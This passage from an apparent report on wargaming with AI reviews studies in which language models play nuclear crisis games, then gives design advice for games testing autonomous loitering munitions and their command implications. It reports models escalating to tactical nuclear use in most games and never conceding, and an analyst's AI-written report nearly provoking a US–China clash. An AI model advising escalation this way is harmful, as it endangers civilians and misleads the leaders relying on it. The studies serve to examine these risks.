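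Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. No model ever made concessions or withdrew. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games.

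Panda and Reddie blame the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to strengthen deterrence. Officials voice their doubts in private, so the training data doesn't include them.

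Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves and finds that they behave differently from one another. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. One of Payne's hypotheses, which Panda and Reddie find reasonable, is that part of the problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Rivera and colleagues' results count against this hypothesis, since the model that escalated most was the only one without this training.

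League and Dawson suspect that a game's design affects whether AI players use nuclear weapons. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let AI players set their own goals and write their own moves. The players avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

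Each version had only a few runs, but the change of goal is the obvious explanation for the difference. League and Dawson's first two versions were much calmer than Payne's games, and the reason for that is less clear. Payne's models chose from a list that included nuclear attacks, while League and Dawson's wrote their own moves and had no set goal. League and Dawson say they don't know which of these differences mattered.

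Other work also suggests that the design of the game affects the results. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), an earlier study by Payne, models in a crisis could negotiate, escalate or take a middle option called "match", and they almost never escalated. Payne called the earlier warnings "overly simplistic", but six months later published the games in which nearly every crisis went nuclear. Lamparth and colleagues also recall that when the US military first replaced human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but nuclear weapons were used more often. Those programs had not learned from the books that Panda and Reddie have in mind.

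But the design of the game does not excuse the models' use of nuclear weapons, because a government that consulted an AI in a crisis would also give it a goal, quite possibly the one that League and Dawson gave Red. To judge the models, we would need to know whether people with the same goal would also have used nuclear weapons, and no human teams played League and Dawson's game.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 situations and collected about 380,000 answers. The answers varied with the model, the prompt and the scenario. In the 76 situations about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for one model to 23 per cent for another. Seven of the eight models recommended this most often when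 advising North Korea. For three models, the share rose when the prompt added that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. When asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

Most of these nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini, the model that most often recommended actual nuclear use, did so in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between two leaders. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 46 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.981³²), about half the rate in Payne's games. The rest may come from the way a crisis builds up over successive turns, or from different models and a longer list of options. Tests that ask only single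 questions will miss any danger that develops as opponents respond to each other.

Wording alone can change the advice models give. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) finds that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. This would fit Panda and Reddie's explanation if Japanese writing on nuclear weapons is more hostile to their use. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland in which every model escalated more when the prompt presented acquiring territory as realistic. The paper concludes that bad prompts are not the only cause of escalation, but the prompt clearly played a part, since it is what changed. The models may also share a bias, perhaps from similar training text, because they all moved in the same direction.

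Panda and Reddie consider it a "category error" to treat games between language models as evidence about human wars. They would rather use the models to write scenarios, help human players think through the enemy's options and analyse notes after a game. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise finds that abstract scenarios with AI players offer little insight into real escalation. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about people, but they want to study the models too, because leaders will increasingly make decisions with an AI's help. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, relays a CNN report of a near-clash that began when a US military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and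 US forces prepared to intercept it.

Each position makes sense for a different role in a game. A language model is a poor substitute for a president because it doesn't share a president's fears and experience. But if the game includes an AI that advises the president, a language model can play that part without being a surrogate for anyone.

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model to find out where the escalation comes from. The model would either write its own moves or pick them from a menu, and either set its own goals or receive them. Comparing these four combinations would show how much each feature of the game adds to the escalation. It would not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because the model's training would be the same in every run. Testing that explanation would require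 models trained on different text. Human teams playing the same four versions would show how much of the escalation is peculiar to machines. League and Dawson want to repeat the work with other models later and also suggest comparing AI players with people.

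## How to design a game that tests an autonomous weapon

In several of the games so far, a design choice largely determined the result. RAND gave its autonomous vehicles no faults, CSBA penalised slow planning, and League and Dawson saw nuclear strikes after they changed one side's goal. Designers cannot avoid such choices, but they can make them deliberately, write them down and change them one at a time to see which ones the result depends on. The platoon that uses loitering munitions to hunt rocket launchers in a forest can serve as an example, from the first question to the final record.

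### A question that a game can answer

A game works better with a specific question, such as whether a brigade commander will let platoons launch an autonomous munition when they expect to lose contact with it. That question includes a person, a choice and a condition that the designers can vary. "How will autonomous munitions change land warfare?" is too broad, because almost anything the players did would count as an answer.

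*The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, sets out what the hub's staff do before any design work. They review earlier research and games, propose a research question and check that a game can answer it. They then agree a contract with whoever commissioned the game, covering its purpose, the expected results and how those results are likely to be used. The question "How often does the munition mistake a tractor for a launcher?" would fail the check because only a field trial can answer it. BAE Systems first developed the concept as part of a bid to supply the hub, so it had a commercial reason to favour a thorough process, but the order of the steps still makes sense.

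The question "Will the munition win us the battle?" should also fail, because wargames do not predict. *The Use and Abuse of War Games* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes an article by Charles Gehrke, who complains that people have judged wargames as forecasts for more than a century.

The players also have to record the decision so that somebody can examine it later. In this game, the brigade commander fills in an order that states the type of target, the search area, the flight time and the mode of control. The commander also needs a real alternative, such as artillery that takes longer to arrive, or the same munition with a person approving each strike. If the autonomous munition is the only option, a launch doesn't show that the players preferred it.

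### Who plays, and what they know

Which positions in the chain of command need live players depends on the question the game is meant to answer. Here, the brigade commander needs a player, and so does the platoon leader who asks for the munition and deals with the result. Referees can stand in for the theatre headquarters if it only passes on orders. If the question were whether ministers would restrict the munition after an accident, the ministers would need players too. *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (Perla and Markowitz, 2009), a study by the research institute CNA for the US Naval War College, recommends free play at every level that matters to the game's purpose.

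The players should know the job. They also need to feel free to make mistakes, because some people are so afraid of being judged that they refuse to make decisions, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. That fear could especially distort a game about autonomous weapons, because an officer who would accept an unsupervised strike in a war may insist on human approval when a superior is watching. It would help to leave players' names out of the record and not have their superiors in the room.

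Designers need to plan what each player sees as carefully as they choose the players. Suppose the munition loses its link and hits a farm truck. The referees know at once, but the platoon leader knows only that the munition has stopped transmitting and that smoke is rising beyond the trees. The brigade's screen shows one munition fewer. The head of government may hear about it that evening from a villager's video. If the referees announce "one truck destroyed" to everybody, they remove a large part of the problem, which is that leaders act on different and outdated accounts of what the machine did. Perla and Markowitz advise that senior players should learn the results from the players below them, not from the referees.

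They also warn that designers tend to represent Blue's sensors in detail and Red's crudely, so Red's players miss things that real commanders would notice. In the forest, Red's soldiers could presumably hear a munition circling overhead and see which vehicles it passed over. Red's players cannot adapt to the weapon unless somebody tells them this.

### Three ways to represent the machine

| Method | How it works | Where it fits | Error it invites |
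|---|---|---|---|
| Rule table | Dice or percentages determine what the weapon detects and attacks | A simple weapon, and many plays | Treating the designers' percentages as findings |
| Human surrogate | A person plays the machine | Early games, and AI that advises a staff | Giving the machine common sense |
| Working software | A program receives data and makes choices | Whether people can check and correct a machine | Treating one program's habits as those of AI in general |

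A rule table is cheap to produce, and anybody can read and change it. Tarraf and colleagues used this method when they altered the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial game. A less obvious weakness of the method is that each dice roll is independent, whereas software repeats its mistakes. Suppose a weapon attacks 5 per cent of the farm trucks it sees. If a referee rolls for each truck, a group of twenty will lose one on average and hardly ever more than four. But the same average could come from software that ignores all twenty trucks on nineteen days and attacks all twenty on the next, because low sun on their tarpaulins makes them look like launchers. The difference matters politically, because a government can apologise for one burned truck, but burning twenty in an afternoon would look deliberate.

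Tables also show deaths only as numbers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery that players are more likely to escalate, even to nuclear use, in very abstract, computer-assisted games because these games hide the ethical consequences of conflict. A designer can easily guard against this possible effect by giving players a photograph or a witness's account along with the casualty figure.

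A designer can start without any software by having people stand in for the AI, as the referees who summarised sensor data did at Fort Benning. Breaking Defense reports that participants at a 2019 Army War College conference found many ways to imitate an AI with ordinary players. The side with the AI could get more time on a chess clock. The other side could see only where its pieces had been a turn earlier, or have its orders take effect a turn late. The designers could put the AI side's commanders in one room and make their opponents communicate through an umpire, or let the AI side post the game board online and collect hundreds of suggestions.

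All of these devices imitate what an AI does well, but a game about autonomous weapons also needs devices that imitate what it does badly. For example, the person playing the munition could receive only the outline of each vehicle and a written matching rule, and have to follow the rule even when the outline obviously belongs to a tractor. Otherwise the player will use common sense without noticing.

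Working software avoids that problem. It may be a language model or a simple program like CSBA's Controller. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a platform on which language models play open-ended wargames. With working software, players can run into faults that nobody planned, but they may also learn the quirks of one program that will be obsolete in a year. Breaking Defense suggests building the game so that designers can plug in a newer AI later. They could then also repeat a game to see what a better program changes.

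When everything in a game is new, a strange result is harder to tell from a fault in the game. According to Defense One (2025), the risks are greatest when designers build a new game system to study a poorly understood question, as most games about autonomous weapons do. One remedy is to try the software first in a familiar game, where experienced players can tell whether its behaviour makes sense. The program should also record why it chose each target. Perla and Markowitz describe a commercial computer game in which software officers carry out the player's orders competently most of the time, but players have difficulty getting a software battalion commander to explain a failed attack.

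For the platoon's munition, a rule table is the best choice because the question is what the commander will permit. Working software would be worth building if the question were whether the platoon leader could spot a bad recommendation.

### A worked example with 100 contacts

The numbers in this example are invented. The munition's sensors detect 100 vehicles, which soldiers call contacts. Eighty are valid targets, and the other 20 are non-targets such as farm trucks. If no one intervened, the munition would attack 90 per cent of the valid targets and 5 per cent of the others, or 72 valid targets and one non-target.

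The link to the platoon works half the time. When it works, a person reviews each attack the munition is about to make, allowing 95 per cent of the right ones and stopping 80 per cent of the wrong ones. When the link is down, the munition attacks without review if the person has only a veto (a human on the loop), and does not attack if the person's approval is required (a human in the loop).

| Mode of control | Right attacks | Wrong attacks |
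|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 72 | 1 |
| Veto | 70.2 | 0.6 |
| Required approval | 34.2 | 0.1 |

Under the veto, the munition makes half of its 72 right attacks alone, and the supervisor lets through 95 per cent of the other half, for a total of 70.2 (36 + 34.2). It also makes 0.5 wrong attacks alone, and the supervisor lets through 20 per cent of the other 0.5, for a total of 0.6. Under required approval, the munition cannot attack alone, so it makes only 34.2 right attacks and 0.1 wrong ones.

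In this table, the munition loses half its usefulness under required approval almost entirely because of link outages, though a commander who saw only the table might blame the approval rule itself. If the link works for a share L of the time, the veto gives 72 × (1 − 0.05L) right attacks and 1 − 0.8L wrong ones, while required approval gives 68.4L and 0.2L.

| Link works | Veto: right | Veto: wrong | Approval: right | Approval: wrong |
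|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 71.6 | 0.92 | 6.8 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 70.2 | 0.6 | 34.2 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 68.8 | 0.28 | 61.6 | 0.18 |
| Always | 68.4 | 0.2 | 68.4 | 0.2 |

The two modes give exactly the same result when the link is perfect, so a designer who assumed a perfect link would report that the choice between them hardly matters. A designer who assumed that jamming left the link working a tenth of the time would report that a veto allows more than ten times as many right attacks. Both would have run the game correctly, and their findings would differ only because they entered different values for L. A report on such a game should therefore state the value of L and show how the results change with it.

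In the same example, when the link works half the time, moving from approval to a veto adds 36 right attacks and 0.5 wrong ones, or 72 right attacks for each extra wrong one. Moving from a veto to no supervision adds only 1.8 right attacks and 0.4 wrong ones, or 4.5 right attacks for each extra wrong one. These ratios stay the same however often the link works, as long as it sometimes works and sometimes fails. So in this example there is a real argument for replacing approval with a veto, and a much weaker one for removing the supervisor.

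Two assumptions make the veto look more effective, though. In the example, the supervisor pays the same attention in both modes, but somebody whose silence counts as consent may not look as closely as somebody who has to press a button. If the supervisor with a veto stopped only 40 per cent of wrong attacks, a link that works half the time would result in 0.8 wrong attacks instead of 0.6. The link in the example also fails at random, whereas a jammer near a village would cut it where the munition is most likely to meet farm trucks. If the link were always down at the moment of a mistake, the veto would prevent no wrong attacks.

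### Errors that players hardly ever see

In the unsupervised case, the munition attacks the wrong vehicle in one contact out of a hundred. Players need time to discuss each contact, so a day's play can perhaps cover ten. About 90 per cent of groups (0.99¹⁰) would therefore see no wrong attack.

The designers would need about 30 plays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong attack (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is just over 0.95). Supervision makes the error rarer and therefore harder to observe. With the half-working link, they would need about 50 plays under the veto and about 300 under required approval. At one play a day, 300 plays would take more than a working year. A fault that appears all at once, like the one with the tarpaulins, is no easier to catch. If it occurs on one day in twenty, the designers would need 59 plays for the same chance of seeing it, even if every play includes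 farm trucks.

A run of plays without a wrong attack is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is low. If ten plays produce 100 contacts in total and no wrong attacks, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, three times the rate in the example.

A computer can roll the dice thousands of times overnight and show how often errors occur under the designers' assumptions. Running more plays with people is a poor way to find this out, because the designers put the error rate into the table themselves. They can instead use the players' time to insert an error and watch how people respond, which a computer cannot show. For example, the munition hits a truck, or it keeps searching after the platoon has moved into its area. The players then have to find out what happened and decide whether to launch another one.

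Players who know that every game contains an inserted error will expect it, and will supervise the munition far more carefully than soldiers do in their third month without an incident. It is better to insert the error in a randomly chosen half of the plays, at varying moments, without telling the players. The plays without an error also show what the players would have done had nothing gone wrong.

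The designers must then avoid reporting the result as though errors were common. Suppose Red retaliates in six of ten plays with an inserted error. In the illustrative case, an error would occur naturally in only about one unsupervised play in ten, so an error followed by retaliation would occur in about 6 per cent of unsupervised plays. This figure is rough, because ten plays is a small sample and the error rate was assumed.

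### Giving Red a second try

Playing the game once shows only how Red players react when the munition surprises them. To learn how an enemy would adapt, designers should have the same players fight it again after they have had time to think about what they saw. Between plays, the players, not the designers, should choose how to spend a limited budget on decoys, jammers, camouflage or moving their launchers.

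The worked example suggests Red might discover that jamming is an excellent defence against required approval but not against a veto. If jamming cuts the share of time the link works from half to a tenth, right attacks under required approval fall from 34.2 to 6.8. Under a veto, the same jamming slightly increases the number of launchers Red loses, because the human has fewer chances to call off right attacks by mistake. It also raises wrong attacks from 0.6 to 0.92. A Red player facing a veto will therefore leave the link alone if he cares only about launchers, but will jam it if he wants pictures of farm trucks destroyed by mistake.

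Red may also build decoys. If it adds twenty plywood launchers and the munition would attack half of them, Blue wastes ten munitions without supervision, six if a supervisor can veto attacks and one if a supervisor must approve them. The last two figures assume that the supervisor recognises a plywood launcher as readily as a farm truck. Blue may then tighten the matching rule, but the munition would miss more real launchers. A sponsor will learn more about the weapon's value from two or three such rounds than from a single battle with an unprepared enemy.

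### From a firefight to a cabinet meeting

A burned truck matters partly because of how governments respond to it, but a tactical game usually ends before they respond. Dobias, Christensen and Freid (2022), in *Gaming Intermediate Force Capabilities*, describe two NATO games that continued into politics. The games were about devices that offer an option between doing nothing and using lethal force, such as laser dazzlers, loud acoustic devices and a directed-energy beam that drives people back.

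Players first played an encounter under detailed tactical rules. They then carried its outcome into a shortened matrix game, in which players argue about what would happen next and a moderator may decide using weighted odds. In the naval game of September 2020, small boats and drones from two hostile countries harassed a NATO task force in a contested waterway. In the land game of April 2021, a militia used civilians as shields while it tried to drive out NATO troops who were training local forces. Each scenario had two versions, one in which NATO had only older equipment and one in which it had the new devices.

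With the older equipment, the task force mostly watched and recorded the harassment, the adversary grew bolder, and the encounter ended with missiles and torpedoes. When the task force shot down a drone with small arms so that a helicopter could land, the adversary used even this small act in an information campaign against the task force. In the matrix game, a neutral country that had supported NATO began to reconsider its support. With the new devices, the adversary became more restrained, and the neutral country moved closer to NATO.

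Dobias and colleagues say the games have shown "conclusively" that such devices help to manage escalation. That is much too strong for what appears to have been one play of each version, and Freid is listed under the US office that promotes the devices. But the design is worth copying, because the scenario stays the same and only the equipment changes, so a designer can trace a political result to a particular event at sea.

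For the munition, one version would require approval for each strike and the other would allow a veto. After the tactical game, the referees would pass on only the events that the outside world could discover, and ministers, allies and the enemy government would argue about what followed. The NATO games mainly passed results up from the encounter to the politicians. A game about autonomous weapons should also pass the politicians' decisions back down to the platoon. If the ministers respond to the burned truck by banning flights without a link, the platoon needs to fight a second battle under that rule to show what it loses.

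The political half of the game needs a Red player who is allowed to lie. In the naval game, the adversary called the beam a "death ray" and spread fake pictures of injuries. NATO's truthful explanations did not help much. An enemy could similarly claim that a rogue machine carried out a strike that a person had approved, or one that never happened.

Perla and Markowitz compare several ways to connect the levels. In one, senior players set aims and rules of engagement in a first game, and other players carry them out in a second. This saves the senior players' time, but they have often left by the time somebody asks to change a rule, so the referees answer in their place. That would be a serious loss in a game about autonomy, because the purpose of the game may be to observe how senior players answer a platoon's request to fly without a link.

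Designers can also reverse the order by playing many tactical encounters beforehand and using the results as a table for the political game, which then moves quickly. This suits rare errors, since the table can include them, but it limits ministers to choices that the designers anticipated. Perla and Markowitz prefer all levels to play in one place at the same time. Each side plans in secret, and the opposing tactical players then work out the result with the referees. Where surprise matters, the referees have to withhold some of the result. For example, Red should not learn this way whether a munition was acting autonomously.

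Playing all the levels together has usually taken a large staff. The Naval War College once used a hundred or more controllers and facilitators for its big games. A group that met in Oxford in 2026 hopes to reduce the labor involved. Small Wars Journal reports that the group took several months to research two scenarios but less than a week to build and run them on a single software platform. The group has yet to combine several platforms across the tactical, operational and strategic levels, which is the difficult part.

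### Seconds, hours and the game clock

Machines can act in seconds, while cabinets take hours. Perla and Markowitz represent each commander's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting as a wheel rolling along a time line. A point on the rim of a wheel with radius *a* traces a series of arches, each 2*a* high and 2π*a* long. The height represents the information the commander has to absorb, and the length represents the time until the next decision. A cabinet's wheel is larger than a platoon leader's, so the cabinet has more information to absorb and more time between decisions.

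In this picture, somebody who decides ten times as fast takes in a tenth as much information. An autonomous munition doesn't fit the picture very well, because it can compare thousands of images with its stored profile in the time a platoon leader needs to read one message. But it checks only for a match with that profile, so it would not detect a white flag.

The practical difficulty is the length of the game. Perla and Markowitz calculate that if each day of a 90-day conflict takes an hour to play, the game lasts 90 hours. Playing at the munition's speed would take far too long, but no player makes the munition's decisions, so the referees can work out a two-hour flight in one go from the settings the players chose. They need to stop the clock only when a person could still change something, such as at launch, when a warning arrives over a working link, or when somebody reports a strike.

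The difference in timescale between the platoon and the cabinet is harder to deal with. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a crisis game about a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard in which five turns covered about 24 hours, or nearly five hours each. In one turn, two munitions with two hours' endurance each could take off, search and run out of fuel, one after the other.

Suppose ministers agree to a ceasefire at noon and the order reaches the platoon at 12.40. If the platoon launched a munition that has no communications link at 12.30, the munition can go on attacking until 14.30, two and a half hours after the ceasefire was agreed. A game in which orders take effect at once would leave out that period and give the ministers no reason to ask which weapons were already in the air. The referees should therefore give every order a realistic delay and keep a list of weapons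 that nobody can recall.

Designers often skip quiet periods with a time jump, but this can go wrong. Perla and Markowitz describe a large computer-driven game in which the air commanders ended the day by ordering continued strikes on certain enemy positions. Overnight, the controllers moved the game forward by several weeks. The enemy changed its line of advance and threatened the friendly capital, while the aircraft kept bombing the positions the enemy had left. Major General Link, one of the players, was understandably annoyed, since real commanders would have redirected the aircraft.

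Like those controllers, an autonomous weapon can keep following its last instructions after the situation has changed. Before any jump, players should therefore state what would make them stop or redirect their forces, and referees should apply those conditions only to units that could receive a new order.

Detailed computer models make it even harder to keep a game on schedule. In Global 21, the largest wargame in the Naval War College's history, more than 700 participants played for nine days of 20 hours each. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026) describes how the college used a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard to help the referees work out whether forces had found and tracked some of the ships.

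In the college's older games, the referees settled results between turns, usually overnight. Sophisticated models take longer, and people have to check the results and make decisions while the models run. The college had a few players serve as Battle Watch officers to make any tactical decisions that came up during this process. Compton and colleagues warn that if a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to fit the turns to the model instead of to the players' decisions.

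Battle Watch officers make sense for crewed ships, where a competent subordinate would make the same decisions. In a game about autonomous weapons, they could spoil the result by adding human judgement to a weapon that is supposed to have none. For example, if the model reports an odd contact, the officer might decide that it is probably a fishing boat. The officer should make decisions only on behalf of people, and the munition should follow its rule table.

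### What to write down

At the British hub, the lead analyst and lead designer plan from the start what data to collect and how to analyse it, and they test this plan in trial plays along with the rules. The game has to be designed to produce the data they need. If the question is whether a commander will accept a lost link, for example, some move must force the commander to choose, because otherwise even a perfect transcript will not answer it.

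For the munition, the record should include every order with its settings, what the commander's screen showed when the order was given, how long the decision took and which alternatives the commander rejected. It should also include requests that the brigade refused, which matter as much as launches. NSI's organisers kept all the outputs of both the human players and the AI-powered adversary. Keeping both also lets analysts check what a software player was responding to.

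A simple addition would be to have commanders write down, before each launch, how many right and wrong attacks they expect. If they would send the munition after 100 contacts expecting no wrong attacks, but the table gives an average of one, they trust the weapon too much. The designers learn this on the first day, before any accident. Asking again after the designers insert an error shows whether the commanders lower their expectations a little or stop using the munition altogether.

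A large game produces more material than analysts can read during play. In Global 21, analysts uploaded several streams of data to MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, which searched them for findings related to the game's research questions. The analysts kept MAGE's findings separate from their own and compared the two afterwards. This was wise, because people who have read a machine's findings may look for evidence that supports them.

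Compton and colleagues found that such tools can struggle to recognise which decisions matter, to combine information from different sources and to separate important developments from background noise. This is a problem for a game about autonomy, because the most important entry in thousands of pages may be a single line in which a platoon leader extends a flight from one hour to two. An analyst who has decided beforehand to track every change in the munition's settings will find that line.

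## What changes for commanders and headquarters

Once a weapon selects its own targets, commanders spend less time judging particular vehicles and more time deciding in advance what the weapon may do. For example, when a platoon leader extends a munition's flight from one hour to two, that may be the last decision anyone makes about what it will hit. The change affects platoons and theatre headquarters differently.

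| | People select each target | The weapon selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon leader decides | Whether to attack this vehicle | Target type, area, flight time and conditions for breaking off |
| Platoon leader knows | What the vehicle and its surroundings look like now | What is likely to be in the area over the next two hours |
| Platoon leader answers for | The attack on this vehicle | The limits, and the decision to launch |
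| Theatre commander decides | Which targets go on the list | Who gets the weapons, which target profiles they carry, and whether a plan is sound |
| Theatre commander knows | A file on each target | Test results, totals and reports from units |
| Theatre commander answers for | Each approved target | The profiles, the allocation and the plans |

### The platoon leader sets limits

People often make mistakes when they pick targets. CNA (2018) found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. A commander who delegates target selection to a weapon therefore replaces one fallible judgement with another, a prediction of what the weapon will do.

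Suppose the munition meets six farm trucks an hour and no launchers, and attacks 5 per cent of the trucks it sees. A one-hour flight then has a 26 per cent chance of attacking a farm truck (1 − 0.95⁶), and a two-hour flight has a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²). To choose between the two flight times, the platoon leader needs to know how many trucks use the forest tracks and whether the farmers are bringing in their hay that afternoon, which a close look at any one vehicle would not show.

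Without a radio link, the munition can break off an attack only on conditions it can check itself. It can stop after two hours or at the edge of the square because it carries a clock and some means of navigation. It can stop when friendly troops enter the forest only if its software can recognise them, and it cannot detect a ceasefire at all. The platoon leader has to cover such cases by keeping soldiers out of the square or choosing a shorter flight.

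The platoon leader also has a new job, keeping track of weapons already in the air. If the leader is wounded at 12.45, the sergeant who takes over inherits a munition that will keep searching until 14.30, under limits the sergeant did not choose and may not know.

### The headquarters allocates machines and checks plans

The theatre headquarters has to approve rocket launchers as a type of target, and with autonomous munitions it also has to approve the stored profile used to recognise them and how closely a shape must match it. If 200 munitions carry the same profile, that one approval largely replaces 200 separate identifications, and one error in it can affect all 200 munitions.

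The headquarters then decides which platoons get the munitions and how to keep two munitions from searching the same square. It may also have to ration supervision. If fifty munitions are in the air and there are only enough operators and radio channels to watch ten, it has to decide which ten. It might sensibly choose the ones nearest to villages, even if another area has more launchers.

Checking plans becomes a larger part of the work too. In the 2026 war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI tools to help prioritize targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This planning software differs from a weapon that picks a target in flight, but it puts a similar strain on the people who approve the results. A board that spent five minutes on each target would have needed 45 days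 of round-the-clock meetings. A headquarters working at this scale will probably end up checking samples, unusual cases and the rules the software uses to rank targets.

Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that command systems that use AI redistribute the thinking across a network of people and machines, as well as speeding up the old process. Adding staff to the theatre commander's target board will therefore not restore the old kind of control if the important judgement is now built into a matching threshold.

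### The dispute over mission command

Officers and researchers disagree about whether the middle levels of command will survive. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that networks will tempt generals to direct squads themselves and bypass the headquarters in between. They compare such a general to a coach who turns into a chess player. A headquarters near the battlefield is also less necessary if a pilot can fly an armed drone from another continent.

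Simonetti and Tripodi expect autonomy to push decisions further up the chain of command. They divide command into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and expect machines to speed up every step except deciding, which would leave little time to decide. They also fear that leaders will treat an AI adviser as an oracle and stop consulting their staffs.

They compare two fast advances. In 1940, Germany's 7th Panzer Division had to make its own decisions in France because nobody could control it in detail from afar. In 2003, the whole chain of command above the US 1st Marine Division could watch its march into Iraq, and the division had freedom of action only because its superiors allowed it. In Afghanistan, superiors often did not allow units that freedom, and a theatre commander approved targets for squads and platoons.

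The Afghan example is good evidence that authority moves upwards when technology permits it. But a theatre commander belongs to the operational level, so the middle of the chain of command took work from the bottom. This is bad for mission command, but it expanded the role of the operational headquarters rather than removing it. The enemy in Afghanistan could also do little to disrupt American communications.

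Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, and recommend that the US military look for uses of AI that take advantage of mission command. According to a summary by ScienceBlog, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they reason that armies delegate because commanders at different levels know different things, and a cleverer headquarters does not change that. A platoon leader might know that last night's rain has closed the eastern track, while the theatre commander knows that an allied battalion will arrive at dusk. AI can help each of them make better use of what they know, but it cannot analyse information it does not have.

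Heitzenrater and colleagues also expect armies to use AI for deception, using software to coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and the movement of real units. That would weaken the temptation that worries Simonetti and Tripodi, or at least the case for giving in to it, because the general's picture of the battlefield would be full of enemy deceptions. A platoon could be fooled too, but it can sometimes get close enough to a launcher to check whether it is real.

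*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that armies that centralise more than the commander's intent may do so because of their military culture. If so, better networks give controlling commanders more opportunity to intervene, but they don't make every commander controlling. In CSBA's third Mosaic game, the Traditional team had no new software, yet it took tactical planning back from its subordinates once losses mounted.

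The RAND report offers only a framework and a preliminary assessment, so neither side has measured how commanders behave. But their disagreement leads to different expectations about what happens when the radio stops working.

### When the link fails

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to attack American decision networks with cyber operations, jamming and long-range strikes.

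In RAND's view, a force that has kept mission command can continue in these conditions because the platoon leader knows what the theatre commander wants and acts on it. A force that depends on direction from above slows down or stops. Simonetti and Tripodi expect that when information is degraded, control of tactical actions will pass to the autonomous weapons, whose programming may not match the moral rules a person would apply. Their broader argument also implies that junior officers will be badly prepared, since they will have spent years carrying out detailed instructions.

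Both could be right about different armies, or about the same army at different times. A general might direct platoons closely while the network works and then, when jamming begins, leave them to leaders who have never had to make their own decisions. A game could test this by letting a senior player control everything for the first few turns and then cutting the link.

Jamming also protects a platoon leader's independence less than the RAND argument implies. It stops a general from giving orders by radio, but it does not affect limits that the general's staff locked into the munition a week earlier. If the theatre headquarters has fixed the profile, area and flight time, and the platoon leader can only press "launch", the decision stays centralised even without radio contact. The headquarters could instead permit any flight of up to two hours and let the platoon leader shorten it to twenty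 minutes on a market day. Whether mission command survives may depend more on who is allowed to change the settings than on the network.

After visiting Ukraine in 2024, Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that both sides used drones heavily, that people piloted most of them remotely, and that both sides jammed the control links because these drones are useless without them. This gives armies a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack alone. According to the policy brief cited at the start, some munitions in Ukraine reportedly already do this in the last stage of flight.

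That is a much smaller delegation than the one in the forest, if an operator has already chosen the vehicle. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and loses its link 500 metres from the target flies without an operator for 18 seconds. The operator can no longer call off the attack if somebody steps out of the vehicle, but has still selected the target. The munition over the forest operates alone for up to two hours, 400 times as long, and selects the target itself. So the reports from Ukraine support the games' assumption that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy. They provide much less evidence about how a platoon leader would handle limits set hours ahead, or whether a headquarters would let one do so.

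### Two Patriot shoot-downs in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides better evidence on how a chain of command handles an automated weapon. During the invasion, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

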